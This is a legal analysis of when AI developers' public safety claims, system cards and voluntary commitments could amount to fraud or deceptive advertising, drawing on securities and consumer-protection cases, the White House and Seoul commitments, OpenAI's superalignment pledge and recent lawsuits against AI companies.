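The Ninth Circuit also allowed a claim over a statement in BP's annual report that management believed the company was complying with environmental law in all material respects. BP later pleaded guilty to criminal negligence over the leak. Anadarko, another oil and gas company, made similar statements before a leak from one of its wells caused a fatal explosion at a house in Colorado. A Texas federal court dismissed most of the claims about those statements. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities*, the judge thought no reasonable investor would read them as a guarantee of full compliance, and treated Anadarko's stated belief that it was complying as an opinion. The words "we believe" therefore do not always protect a company.

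### When an opinion misleads

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers and other companies were lawful. The federal government later alleged that some of the payments were illegal kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares sued. An appeals court let the suit proceed on the ground that the opinion had turned out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that an opinion's turning out to be wrong was not enough for the suit to proceed.

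Under *Omnicare*, an opinion can make a company liable in three ways. The speaker may not sincerely hold the opinion. The statement may contain a false fact, which Troutman's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Draws Distinction Between Factual Misstatements and Factual Omissions* calls "embedded." Or the speaker may omit facts about how it formed the opinion, if those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the statement to mean, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015).

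Suppose a developer announces, "We believe this model is safe, because outside experts tested it for six months." If nobody at the company believed it was safe, the opinion is insincere. If the experts had the model for only six days, the announcement contains a false statement of fact, even if the belief is sincere. Now suppose the developer says only "We believe this model is safe," and nobody has tested it. The belief might be sincere and the sentence contains no false statement of fact, but most readers would assume that a developer had run some tests before saying so. Kagan gave a similar example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

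An opinion does not mislead merely because someone at the company disagreed with it. Kagan thought a company could state its view of the law without mentioning one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved that view. One dissenting tester would probably matter no more than that junior lawyer. It would be different if the whole testing team had advised against release and the company had nobody else qualified to judge, because a reader would be unlikely to guess that "we believe" referred only to the executives.

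*Omnicare* interpreted a statute on share offerings under which investors usually do not have to prove an intention to deceive, so someone suing an AI developer for deceit would have to prove more. Still, its rule on omitted facts closely resembles the Restatement's rule that people commit fraud when they imply a basis for a statement that they know they lack. A plaintiff could use *Omnicare* to show that an opinion implied some testing, and then prove separately that the executive knew there had been none.

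### Half-truths, silence and forecasts

"Tested by outside experts before release" could be literally true and still mislead, if the experts had urged the company not to release the model. Lawyers call such a statement a half-truth. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. She compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he "had dessert".

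Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the use of that oil in ships. Its share price fell by about 41 percent when it announced a drop in demand for storage, and investors said it should have warned them how much of its storage depended on the oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone could not support a private claim under the main federal rule against securities fraud, even where another regulation required disclosure. The investors had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

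On this reasoning, a developer that publishes nothing about its testing has made a pure omission, while one that advertises outside testing and hides the experts' objections has told a half-truth. Many cases would fall between the two, such as when the experts tested an earlier version or had a week when they wanted a month. Sotomayor expressly declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth. It probably depends on whether the missing detail undercuts what the reader took from the statement. If readers want to know whether someone independent looked for dangers, it matters that the model gained the ability to send money after the tests, but not that its tone of voice changed.

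*Macquarie* does not prevent liability for silence under other laws. For example, BMW's failure to tell Ira Gore that his car had been repainted was fraud under Alabama law. State law can also require a manufacturer to warn of dangers even if it does not advertise.

Securities law gives extra protection to forecasts. Under a 1995 statute, public companies are generally not liable to investors for a forward-looking statement if they identify it as one and attach meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The protection does not cover statements made in an initial public offering or false statements of present fact made alongside a forecast.

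In a suit by investors in the coal company Peabody Energy, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2022) found that the company's safety statements before a mine fire were puffery, meaning they were too general to matter to investors. The court treated Peabody's later estimates of when the mine could reopen as forecasts, or opinions "based on incomplete and evolving information". But it let the investors continue with claims about how Peabody had described the fire itself, according to A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022).

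An AI developer's prediction that its next model will be safer is like Peabody's reopening estimates, while its statement that a monitoring system is already running is more like Peabody's description of the fire. If an injured user sued for deceit, the 1995 statute would not apply, and a promise about future conduct would raise the question of whether the developer meant to keep it.

### Claims that imply evidence

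Consumer-protection law can apply to statements that a company could not prove or disprove when it made them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, said in a 1984 policy statement on advertising that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. If the advertisement claims a particular kind of support, for example by saying "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that support. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of getting evidence, what experts would expect, and the consequences if the claim is false.

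An advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before it runs the advertisement. A developer that claims its chatbot blocks all instructions for making weapons, without having tested this, has broken the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC would probably expect good evidence for a safety claim, since someone could get hurt if it is false. "Safety is core to our mission" needs no evidence because it makes no objective claim.

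In November 2024, the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI scanners that screen people for weapons. Many of its customers were schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. It paid no fine, but agreed not to misrepresent what its scanners can do and to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the dispute concerned its past marketing, not the value of its technology.

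As with the state consumer-protection statutes, a breach of the FTC's rule isn't necessarily deceit, and consumers cannot sue under the FTC's statute themselves. But an advertiser's lack of test files would help someone suing for fraud, because it would show that the claim had no basis. The remaining question would be whether the person who approved the claim knew that.

### What "20x more usage" means

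The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has applied consumer-protection law to an AI developer's advertising in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a case about usage limits, not safety. Two subscribers are suing over Anthropic's Max plans for its Claude models. Anthropic advertised a $100 plan with "5x more usage" than its Pro plan and a $200 plan with "20x more usage". Those multiples apply to each five-hour session, but subscribers also have a weekly limit, which does not rise by the same multiples. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one model, the $100 plan gave only 3.5 times as much weekly usage as Pro, and the $200 plan only six times as much.

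Anthropic replied that it had disclosed both limits on its website. It accused the subscribers of ignoring the wording of its promises, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. One of the main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage" that led to a qualifying statement, but the explanation that the extra usage applied per session was on another page.

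On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ruled that the Claude Max advertising was "plausibly misleading". He reasoned that customers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect five or twenty times as much usage each month. California's test is whether a significant portion of consumers, acting reasonably, could be misled. Judges rarely dismiss a case on that ground before hearing evidence. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Tse noted the per-session disclosure was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages". He allowed the plaintiffs' claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed, and let one plaintiff continue under a state consumer law. He dismissed several other claims, with permission to amend.

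Tse has not found that Anthropic misled anyone, let alone intentionally, and the subscribers may still lose. The ruling is relevant to safety claims because of how Tse treated the disclosure. But "20x more usage" is a definite claim that anyone with the figures can check, so the ruling would give little help to a plaintiff challenging a vaguer one such as "built with safety in mind."

### Does a system card cure a reassuring message?

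When AI developers release a new model, they often publish a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, limits and known problems. A developer accused of hiding a danger may answer that it disclosed the danger there. Suppose a developer promises "safe answers to everyday health questions" on its chatbot's sign-up page. The system card, published the same day, reports that the model recommended a dangerous dose of medicine in 3% of test conversations. A user who has read only the sign-up page follows such a recommendation and is poisoned.

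Massey tried a similar defense, arguing that investors could have checked a government website that listed every safety violation at its mines. Securities lawyers call this "truth on the market". The judge replied that Massey would have to prove that the information had reached the public with enough "intensity and credibility" to counterbalance the misleading impression, and that this was a question of fact that could not be decided so early in the case. The defense should be weaker against ordinary users than against investors. Professional analysts read dull documents, and their trades can move the share price that other investors pay, but a person asking an AI about a dose has no one reading the system card on their behalf.

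Some readers could not plausibly say that the sign-up page misled them. If a hospital's engineers studied the card before buying the model, the hospital knew that the model failed in three conversations in a hundred. A user who saw that failure rate stated plainly beside the promise would also have a weak case. A "learn more" link would protect the developer much less, particularly if the warning were deep in a long technical document.

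A card can clarify an ambiguous message more easily than it can reverse a clear one. Anthropic could at least argue that its help page specified which period "20x" referred to. But a reader who is promised safe answers does not expect a card to disclose that some of them are dangerous. The card would need to be more prominent the more directly it contradicts the message.

The wording of the system card also matters. Massey had warned investors that violations "occur from time to time". In 2009, regulators issued 202 citations for serious violations at Upper Big Branch and shut down parts of the mine 54 times. The judge found the warning inconsistent with numbers like those. A system card saying that a model "may occasionally make mistakes" would have the same flaw if the developer knew that the model regularly recommended dangerous doses. A card also cannot cure an omission if it leaves out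 the same fact. The government website did not mention that Massey's guards allegedly tipped off miners when inspectors arrived, so the judge held that the website could not have cured that omission.

If the card fails as a defense, it may become evidence against the developer. The developer published it, and its contents and date show that someone there knew the failure rate when the sign-up page went live. The developer could no longer say that the danger was unknown, but the plaintiff would still need to connect that knowledge to whoever approved the promise.

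The card also gives the developer an argument against punitive damages. Deceivers do not usually publish the truth, and in *Gore* it helped BMW that it had not tried to hide evidence. A jury might conclude that the marketing staff were careless, not deceitful, because they never read the card. The plaintiff could answer that the company told the truth to experts and something else to the people least likely to check. Drafts of the sign-up page might settle the matter. If an employee proposed putting the failure rate beside the promise, and a manager refused because the company would lose subscribers, publishing the card would no longer look like evidence of candor.

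## When is a broken safety commitment deceit?

A developer's records can show that "Outside experts tested this model" is false on the day the claim appears. A promise such as "Outside experts will test every model we release" is harder to call false, because it isn't broken until the company releases an untested model, and even then the company may have meant what it said. Courts deal with this by treating a promise as an implied statement that the speaker intends to keep it. A speaker who has no such intention is lying when they make the promise, which lawyers call promissory fraud.

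### What a plaintiff must prove

Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1902. False Promise* (2025), the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made them a promise, did not intend to keep it when making it, and intended them to rely on it. They must also prove that they reasonably relied on the promise, that the defendant did not keep it, that they suffered harm, and that their reliance was a substantial factor in causing it.

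A sincere promise isn't fraud, even if the speaker had no good reason to expect to keep it. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), a California appeals court declined to recognize a "negligent false promise" (the passage appears in Alexi's *Does a false promise constitute a negligent false promise?*). So a chief executive who sincerely but carelessly promises more testing than her company can manage hasn't committed even negligent misrepresentation.

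Breaking a promise on purpose is not enough either. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, promised in its contracts that the loans it sold would be of good quality, and the government accused it of knowingly selling bad ones. A trial judge imposed penalties of about $1.3 billion, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed that decision in 2016. According to Simpson Thacher (2016), the judges held that where the alleged lie is a promise in a contract, the fraudulent intent must exist when the parties make the contract, and "a subsequent, willful breach" cannot prove it. Davis Polk (2016) noted that the government had not tried to show that Countrywide never meant to keep its promise.

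AI developers usually describe their safety commitments as voluntary, but a promise can be fraudulent even if nobody could enforce it as a contract. In *Tenzer v. Superscope, Inc* (1985), company director Michael Tenzer said the company's president had promised him over the telephone a 10 percent fee for finding a buyer for its headquarters. Tenzer found a buyer but never got the fee. The Supreme Court of California let him sue for fraud, even though state law required such agreements to be in writing, which would ordinarily have ruled out a contract claim. The court also warned that a plaintiff who can prove only that the defendant broke an oral promise "will never reach a jury".

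People rarely admit that they never meant to keep a promise, so plaintiffs usually have to argue from circumstances. Any of the following can help to show a dishonest intention:

- The speaker repudiated the promise soon after making it.
- The speaker did not even try to keep it.
- The speaker was insolvent, or had no means of keeping it and no reasonable prospect of finding them.
- The speaker went on giving assurances after it was clear that they would not perform.
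- The speaker's private statements or plans contradicted it.

The Supreme Court of California took most of these from a leading treatise on torts. The point about prospects comes from *Court Of Chancery Explains Promissory Fraud*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2013 Delaware decision. A guide to promissory fraud in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, recommends looking for contradictory statements and conduct. Delay is weaker evidence. In a 1991 opinion that Alexi quotes, a California appeal court said only that failing to carry out a pledge immediately has "some evidentiary value".

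Suppose a developer promises in March to hire fifty safety engineers by December, and hires none. If its directors had approved a budget in February with no money for the hires, and nobody planned to change that budget, the promise was probably a lie. If the budget included fifty salaries and the finance chief cut them in June because revenue had fallen, the company changed its mind. Outsiders would see the same broken promise in both cases, so documents from before the promise are usually better evidence of whether it was a lie than anything that happened afterward.

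If a developer promised to hire engineers but had no plan to do so, the promise would count under the deceit factor, as King's false promises did in *Simon v. San Paolo*.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

AI developers made their best-known safety promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those that existed at the time.

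Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

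A zero meant only that the researchers had found no sufficient public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A plaintiff can use the scores to decide where to ask for documents, but they don't show that anyone broke a promise, let alone signed one in bad faith.

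In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a second set of commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and which risks it would treat as intolerable. The companies also agreed that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government announced that they would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

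A deadline makes a promise much easier to check. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), which tracked compliance, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. That December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other eight of the 20 signatories had published none, including all three Chinese signatories that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) identifies.

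Those eight companies broke a definite promise. A court might also treat publishing nothing for ten months after the deadline as some evidence of dishonest intent. But a half-finished draft from the summer of 2024 would suggest that a company had meant to comply when it signed.

Companies that did publish a framework often promised little in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These scores rate the commitments in each framework, not whether the company keeps them.

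Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The vagueness also makes a fraud claim harder, because a developer that says it "may consider" a pause has promised almost nothing it could break.

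### A fifth of the computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort a specific share of its computing power, saying it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

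Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work in reporting that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman responded to Leike's criticism by thanking him and writing that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

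In April 2026 the *New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI safety work, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Florida's attorney general repeated the 1 to 2 percent figure when suing OpenAI and Altman that June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates the pledge to 2022, a year too early, and describes it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, leaving out "secured to date". Florida would still have to prove its allegations.

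Whether the team was behind schedule could depend on which total the two percent refers to, and neither Tech Brew nor the Florida Attorney General specifies this. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 500 a year later. Its pledge would then be 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. Two percent of the later total would be ten units, which would put the team ahead of schedule, while two percent of the original total would be two units, three fewer than the yearly share.

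Kahn's sources all said the team's share was nowhere near a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. One of them said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could try to count other teams' work. It could also argue that it had three years left to keep the promise when it disbanded the team, though disbanding the team makes it harder to believe that most of the computing power was still to come.

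Whether the pledge was deceitful depends largely on when the shortage began, and Kahn's sources disagreed about that. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without its most influential defender. If they are right, OpenAI probably changed its priorities. But one source said the team had lacked computing power from the start. In that case, OpenAI may never have tried to keep its promise, which would be much stronger evidence that it had not intended to keep it.

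A plaintiff could also argue that OpenAI was reporting a decision it had already made, because it used the present tense when it wrote "we are dedicating" the computing power. According to Kahn, the company reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so there should be records of what it allocated in the summer of 2023. Without them, the public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is stronger than the evidence that it lied when making it.

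Even with those records, someone harmed by ChatGPT would have trouble using the pledge to win punitive damages. The pledge concerned future systems, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Few users could say they had relied on it. But OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, and a researcher who had turned down another job to join the team would have a much better argument.

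### Late documents from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a short system card. It published one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Critics thought the experimental label made little difference because the public could already use the model.

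xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft framework, which it said it would revise within three months. It missed that date and published the final version in August 2025. In July it had released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, and that document also appeared in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

Google's delay looks like a lapse, or a disagreement about what counts as a release. Publishing the model card three weeks late suggests that the company intended to publish it. If an email showed that a Google manager had decided to launch first and write the card later, that would be evidence of a deliberate breach in March 2025. Under the *Countrywide* rule, it would not show that Google was insincere when it made its commitments in 2023 and 2024.

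The case against xAI is somewhat stronger because the company set its own deadline only three months ahead. If nobody was working on the revision in February 2025 or planning to start, a court could infer that xAI made the deadline up. The draft is evidence against that, since a company that didn't intend to have a framework would have had little reason to draft one. The final version is also evidence against it, though a skeptic might say xAI finished it only because outsiders had complained.

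Neither company's delay shows that it lied about the tests themselves. A missing document is a pure omission unless the company says, for example, that a report is finished when none exists.

### Changing a promise in the open

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that pausing would not help anyone if rivals kept going. The company said it would instead publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals.

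When a company announces such a change, people who rely on the framework afterward can read the new terms, but the announcement does not prove that the old promise was sincere. No public memo from 2023 shows Anthropic's leaders agreeing to abandon the pause as soon as it became expensive. Such a memo would be good evidence of promissory fraud, no matter how candid they were three years later.

The period just before a developer revises a safety commitment deserves more attention than the revision itself. Suppose a developer's executives decide in October to drop a promise but don't announce the change until February. If they cite the promise to customers in December, they are giving an assurance they know is out of date. That could be deceit even if the company made the promise honestly and later had good reasons to drop it.

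Many developers also reserve the right to change their frameworks, and some specify when they might. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reader who sees that condition can't reasonably treat the safeguards as unconditional. But a company may be telling a half-truth if it advertises the safeguards as firm while planning to use the condition as soon as it can.

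Stelling and colleagues recorded how the wording of companies' commitments had changed, and found that several companies had weakened theirs without clear justification. They observed that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. The reasons would matter to a court mainly as evidence of when the company changed its mind.

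### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Regulators can act on a broken promise even if the company meant to keep it. The FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy promise as a deceptive practice. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations and accepted an order that banned further misrepresentations. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

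The same approach could work for AI safety. A developer might promise in its terms of service to have outsiders test every model, and then stop doing so. A first FTC case would probably end in an order, like the one against Evolv, and large penalties would follow if the developer broke it. Some states have gone further by statute. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

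Companies also make promises easier to enforce when they repeat them in the present tense. "We will test every model" states an intention, but "We test every model, as our framework requires" is a claim of fact that the company makes again each time it publishes the sentence. A plaintiff can then prove that the person who approved the latest version knew it was false, without proving what anyone intended in 2023. The *Countrywide* judges allowed for this argument. According to Davis Polk, the government could have relied on later misrepresentations outside the contracts if it had shown that Countrywide made them with fraudulent intent.

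A promise to an official with the power to object is also harder to break than a promise to the public. In October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its conversion into a more conventional company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. It signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities in the state. Among other things, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. It also agreed to keep taking measures to reduce the risks of AI to teenagers and others.

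Bonta gave up his objection partly in exchange for these promises, so he would have strong grounds for complaint if OpenAI broke them. Ordinary users probably could not enforce the memorandum, but they might use it as evidence that OpenAI knew by October 2025 that its products could put teenagers at risk. A breach would not establish deceit without proof of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they signed. If they never meant to comply, they would have deceived a public official, and promises of that kind can be criminal when made to the federal government. The Department of Justice's *False Statements as to Future Actions*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, treats a promise made with no "present intention of performance" as a possible false statement under federal law.

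### What the jury decided in Musk v. OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over OpenAI's promises ended without a decision on whether they were sincere. Elon Musk helped found the company as a nonprofit in 2015 and contributed $38 million in its first years. He accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it toward profit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and a court order undoing OpenAI's for-profit structure. Altman denied at trial that he had betrayed Musk.

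On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The jurors never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

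OpenAI therefore won the case, but the trial did not settle whether its early promises were honest. The University of Western Australia's commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described a verdict of this kind as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The claims before the jury were also for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not deceit.

Some of the trial evidence could reappear in other cases. The Florida Attorney General cites press reports about Brockman's private diary, including a line from 2017, "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit", and another about "maybe" switching to a for-profit. These entries are weak evidence of what the founders intended in 2015, when they announced a nonprofit free from the need to make money. They would be more useful against a promise that OpenAI made after Brockman wrote them. Even then, the first line could show either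 that he knew a promise of commitment would be false or that he was unwilling to make one for that reason.

The same kind of deadline could bar claims over the superalignment pledge. California generally allows three years to sue for fraud, starting when the plaintiff discovered the facts or should have. If a researcher joined OpenAI because of the pledge, and its leaders were already refusing the researcher's requests for chips in the autumn of 2023, the time to sue may have run out by the end of 2026. Someone who first had reason to suspect the shortage when Kahn reported it in May 2024 would probably have until May 2027.

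## Whose knowledge counts as the company's, and how is it proved?

A company can lie only through its employees, and in a large company the people who know about a danger are often not the ones who write about safety. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer finds that its chatbot encourages delusions in very long conversations, and tells her team. A marketing writer then puts "Safe however long you chat" on the company's website. The claim is false, but the writer believes it and the researcher has never seen it. Whether the company deceived anyone depends on how a court attributes employees' knowledge to their employer.

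### When nobody knows the whole story

An employer generally owes compensation for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the writer had read the research and published the sentence anyway, the developer would be liable for his lie even if no executive knew about it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, distinguish this rule from one that treats the intent of high-level officials as the company's own. Under either rule, it is hard to show that the developer lied here, because neither employee said anything they disbelieved. The writer might still have committed fraud if his sentence implied a basis he knew he lacked.

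Courts in fraud cases usually look for a person who knew that the statement was false and helped make it. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a suit by investors, the federal appeals court in New Orleans considered only the knowledge of officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it, and refused to pool what everyone at the company knew. Under that approach, if the writer had asked the head of safety about long conversations and she had knowingly given him a false answer, her knowledge would count, even though he wrote the sentence in good faith.

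Some courts have pooled employees' knowledge for other purposes. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals as federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that if several employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all", and the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction. Pooling makes sense for a duty to report, which a bank can break by failing to put its information together. It also stops a company from benefiting when its departments don't share information. But it is a poor test for deceit, because it could treat a company as dishonest when every employee involved was honest. In the chatbot example, pooling shows that the company was badly organized, and it may well have been negligent.

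A plaintiff who cannot yet identify who lied may be able to argue that the false claim was so major that someone senior must have known it was false. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to know it was false would have approved such an announcement. A developer's false claim that outsiders had tested its main model might support the same inference. A false claim about how the model behaves in the ninth hour of a conversation probably would not, since executives could easily be unaware of the problem.

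### Who is senior enough in California

California adds a condition before a company has to pay punitive damages. Under section 3294(b) of the Civil Code, an employer owes them for an employee's conduct only if it knew the employee was unfit and employed him anyway in conscious disregard of others, authorized or ratified the wrongful conduct, or was itself guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. In a corporation, the knowledge, approval or misconduct must be that of an officer, director or managing agent. The punitive award over talc in Old Spice failed because this last requirement was not met.

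The leading case on managing agents is the California Supreme Court's *White v. Ultramar, Inc.* (1999). Thomas White worked in a convenience store and testified at a former manager's hearing for unemployment benefits. Lorraine Salla, who supervised the area's stores, fired him the same day. She said she fired him for taking a soda without paying, but he said the reason was his testimony. The jury awarded him $42,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

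The California Supreme Court held that a managing agent must exercise "substantial discretionary authority" over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy, and that the power to hire and fire is not enough. Salla met that test because her superiors had left her to run eight stores with at least 65 employees. A person's job title does not decide the question. In *Egan*, an earlier insurance case the court relied on, a claims manager and a claims analyst had enough discretion over claims that their decisions amounted to making policy case by case.

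Later cases have made the test stricter, at least in its wording. According to the appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy, corporate policy now means formal policies that affect a substantial part of the company and are likely to come to its leaders' attention. A California appeals court used that definition to throw out a punitive award because none of the three employees accused of discrimination met the test. In another case the firm reports, an employee had complained of harassment to a regional manager responsible for about 25 drugstores, and the appeals court let the claim for punitive damages proceed because it considered the manager's authority enough evidence.

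At an AI developer, a head of safety who can stop a release would probably be a managing agent, but a researcher who can only recommend stopping it probably would not. A company could therefore reduce its exposure to punitive damages by giving its safety staff only advisory roles, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result in *White*, partly addressed this problem. He wrote that a company should not escape punitive damages by having high-level managers issue a formal policy while lower-level employees have broad discretion to depart from it. If a developer's policy requires a safety review but product managers routinely waive it, a court following Mosk could look at what the product managers do.

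Senior people can also make a junior employee's wrong the company's own by ratifying it. The Restatement passage that the California Supreme Court quoted refers to an employer who approves an outrageous act "with full knowledge of the act and the way in which it was done". Continuing to employ the wrongdoer may not be enough. Horvitz & Levy describe a case in which an appeals court rejected the argument that Rite Aid had ratified a store manager's conduct by keeping him in his job. If a vice president learned that the chatbot sentence was false and told marketing to leave it up, that would be much stronger evidence of ratification, and it would also be a new deception by the vice president.

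Florida's punitive damages statute has a comparable rule, but it refers to "officers, directors, or managers" who knowingly condoned, ratified or consented to the conduct. It also allows punitive damages if the company's own gross negligence contributed to the loss. A Florida plaintiff may therefore have less need to find a dishonest executive.

### Two attempts to plead senior knowledge

In two sets of lawsuits against OpenAI, plaintiffs try to connect a warning to somebody with enough authority. Both sets concern what the company did about a dangerous user, so the claims are mainly of conscious disregard of safety, but they raise the same problem of proof as a claim of deceit.

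In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the authorities. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company had closed it. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The company told reporters that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026), but it did not contact them until after the shooting.

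Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty complaints that people present at the shooting filed in September against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman "ratified" it.

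Section 3294(b) also uses the word "ratified." "On information and belief" means that the plaintiff believes the claim but cannot yet prove it firsthand. OpenAI denies the central claim, and no court has decided whether it is true. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and said that political and public relations factors played no part.

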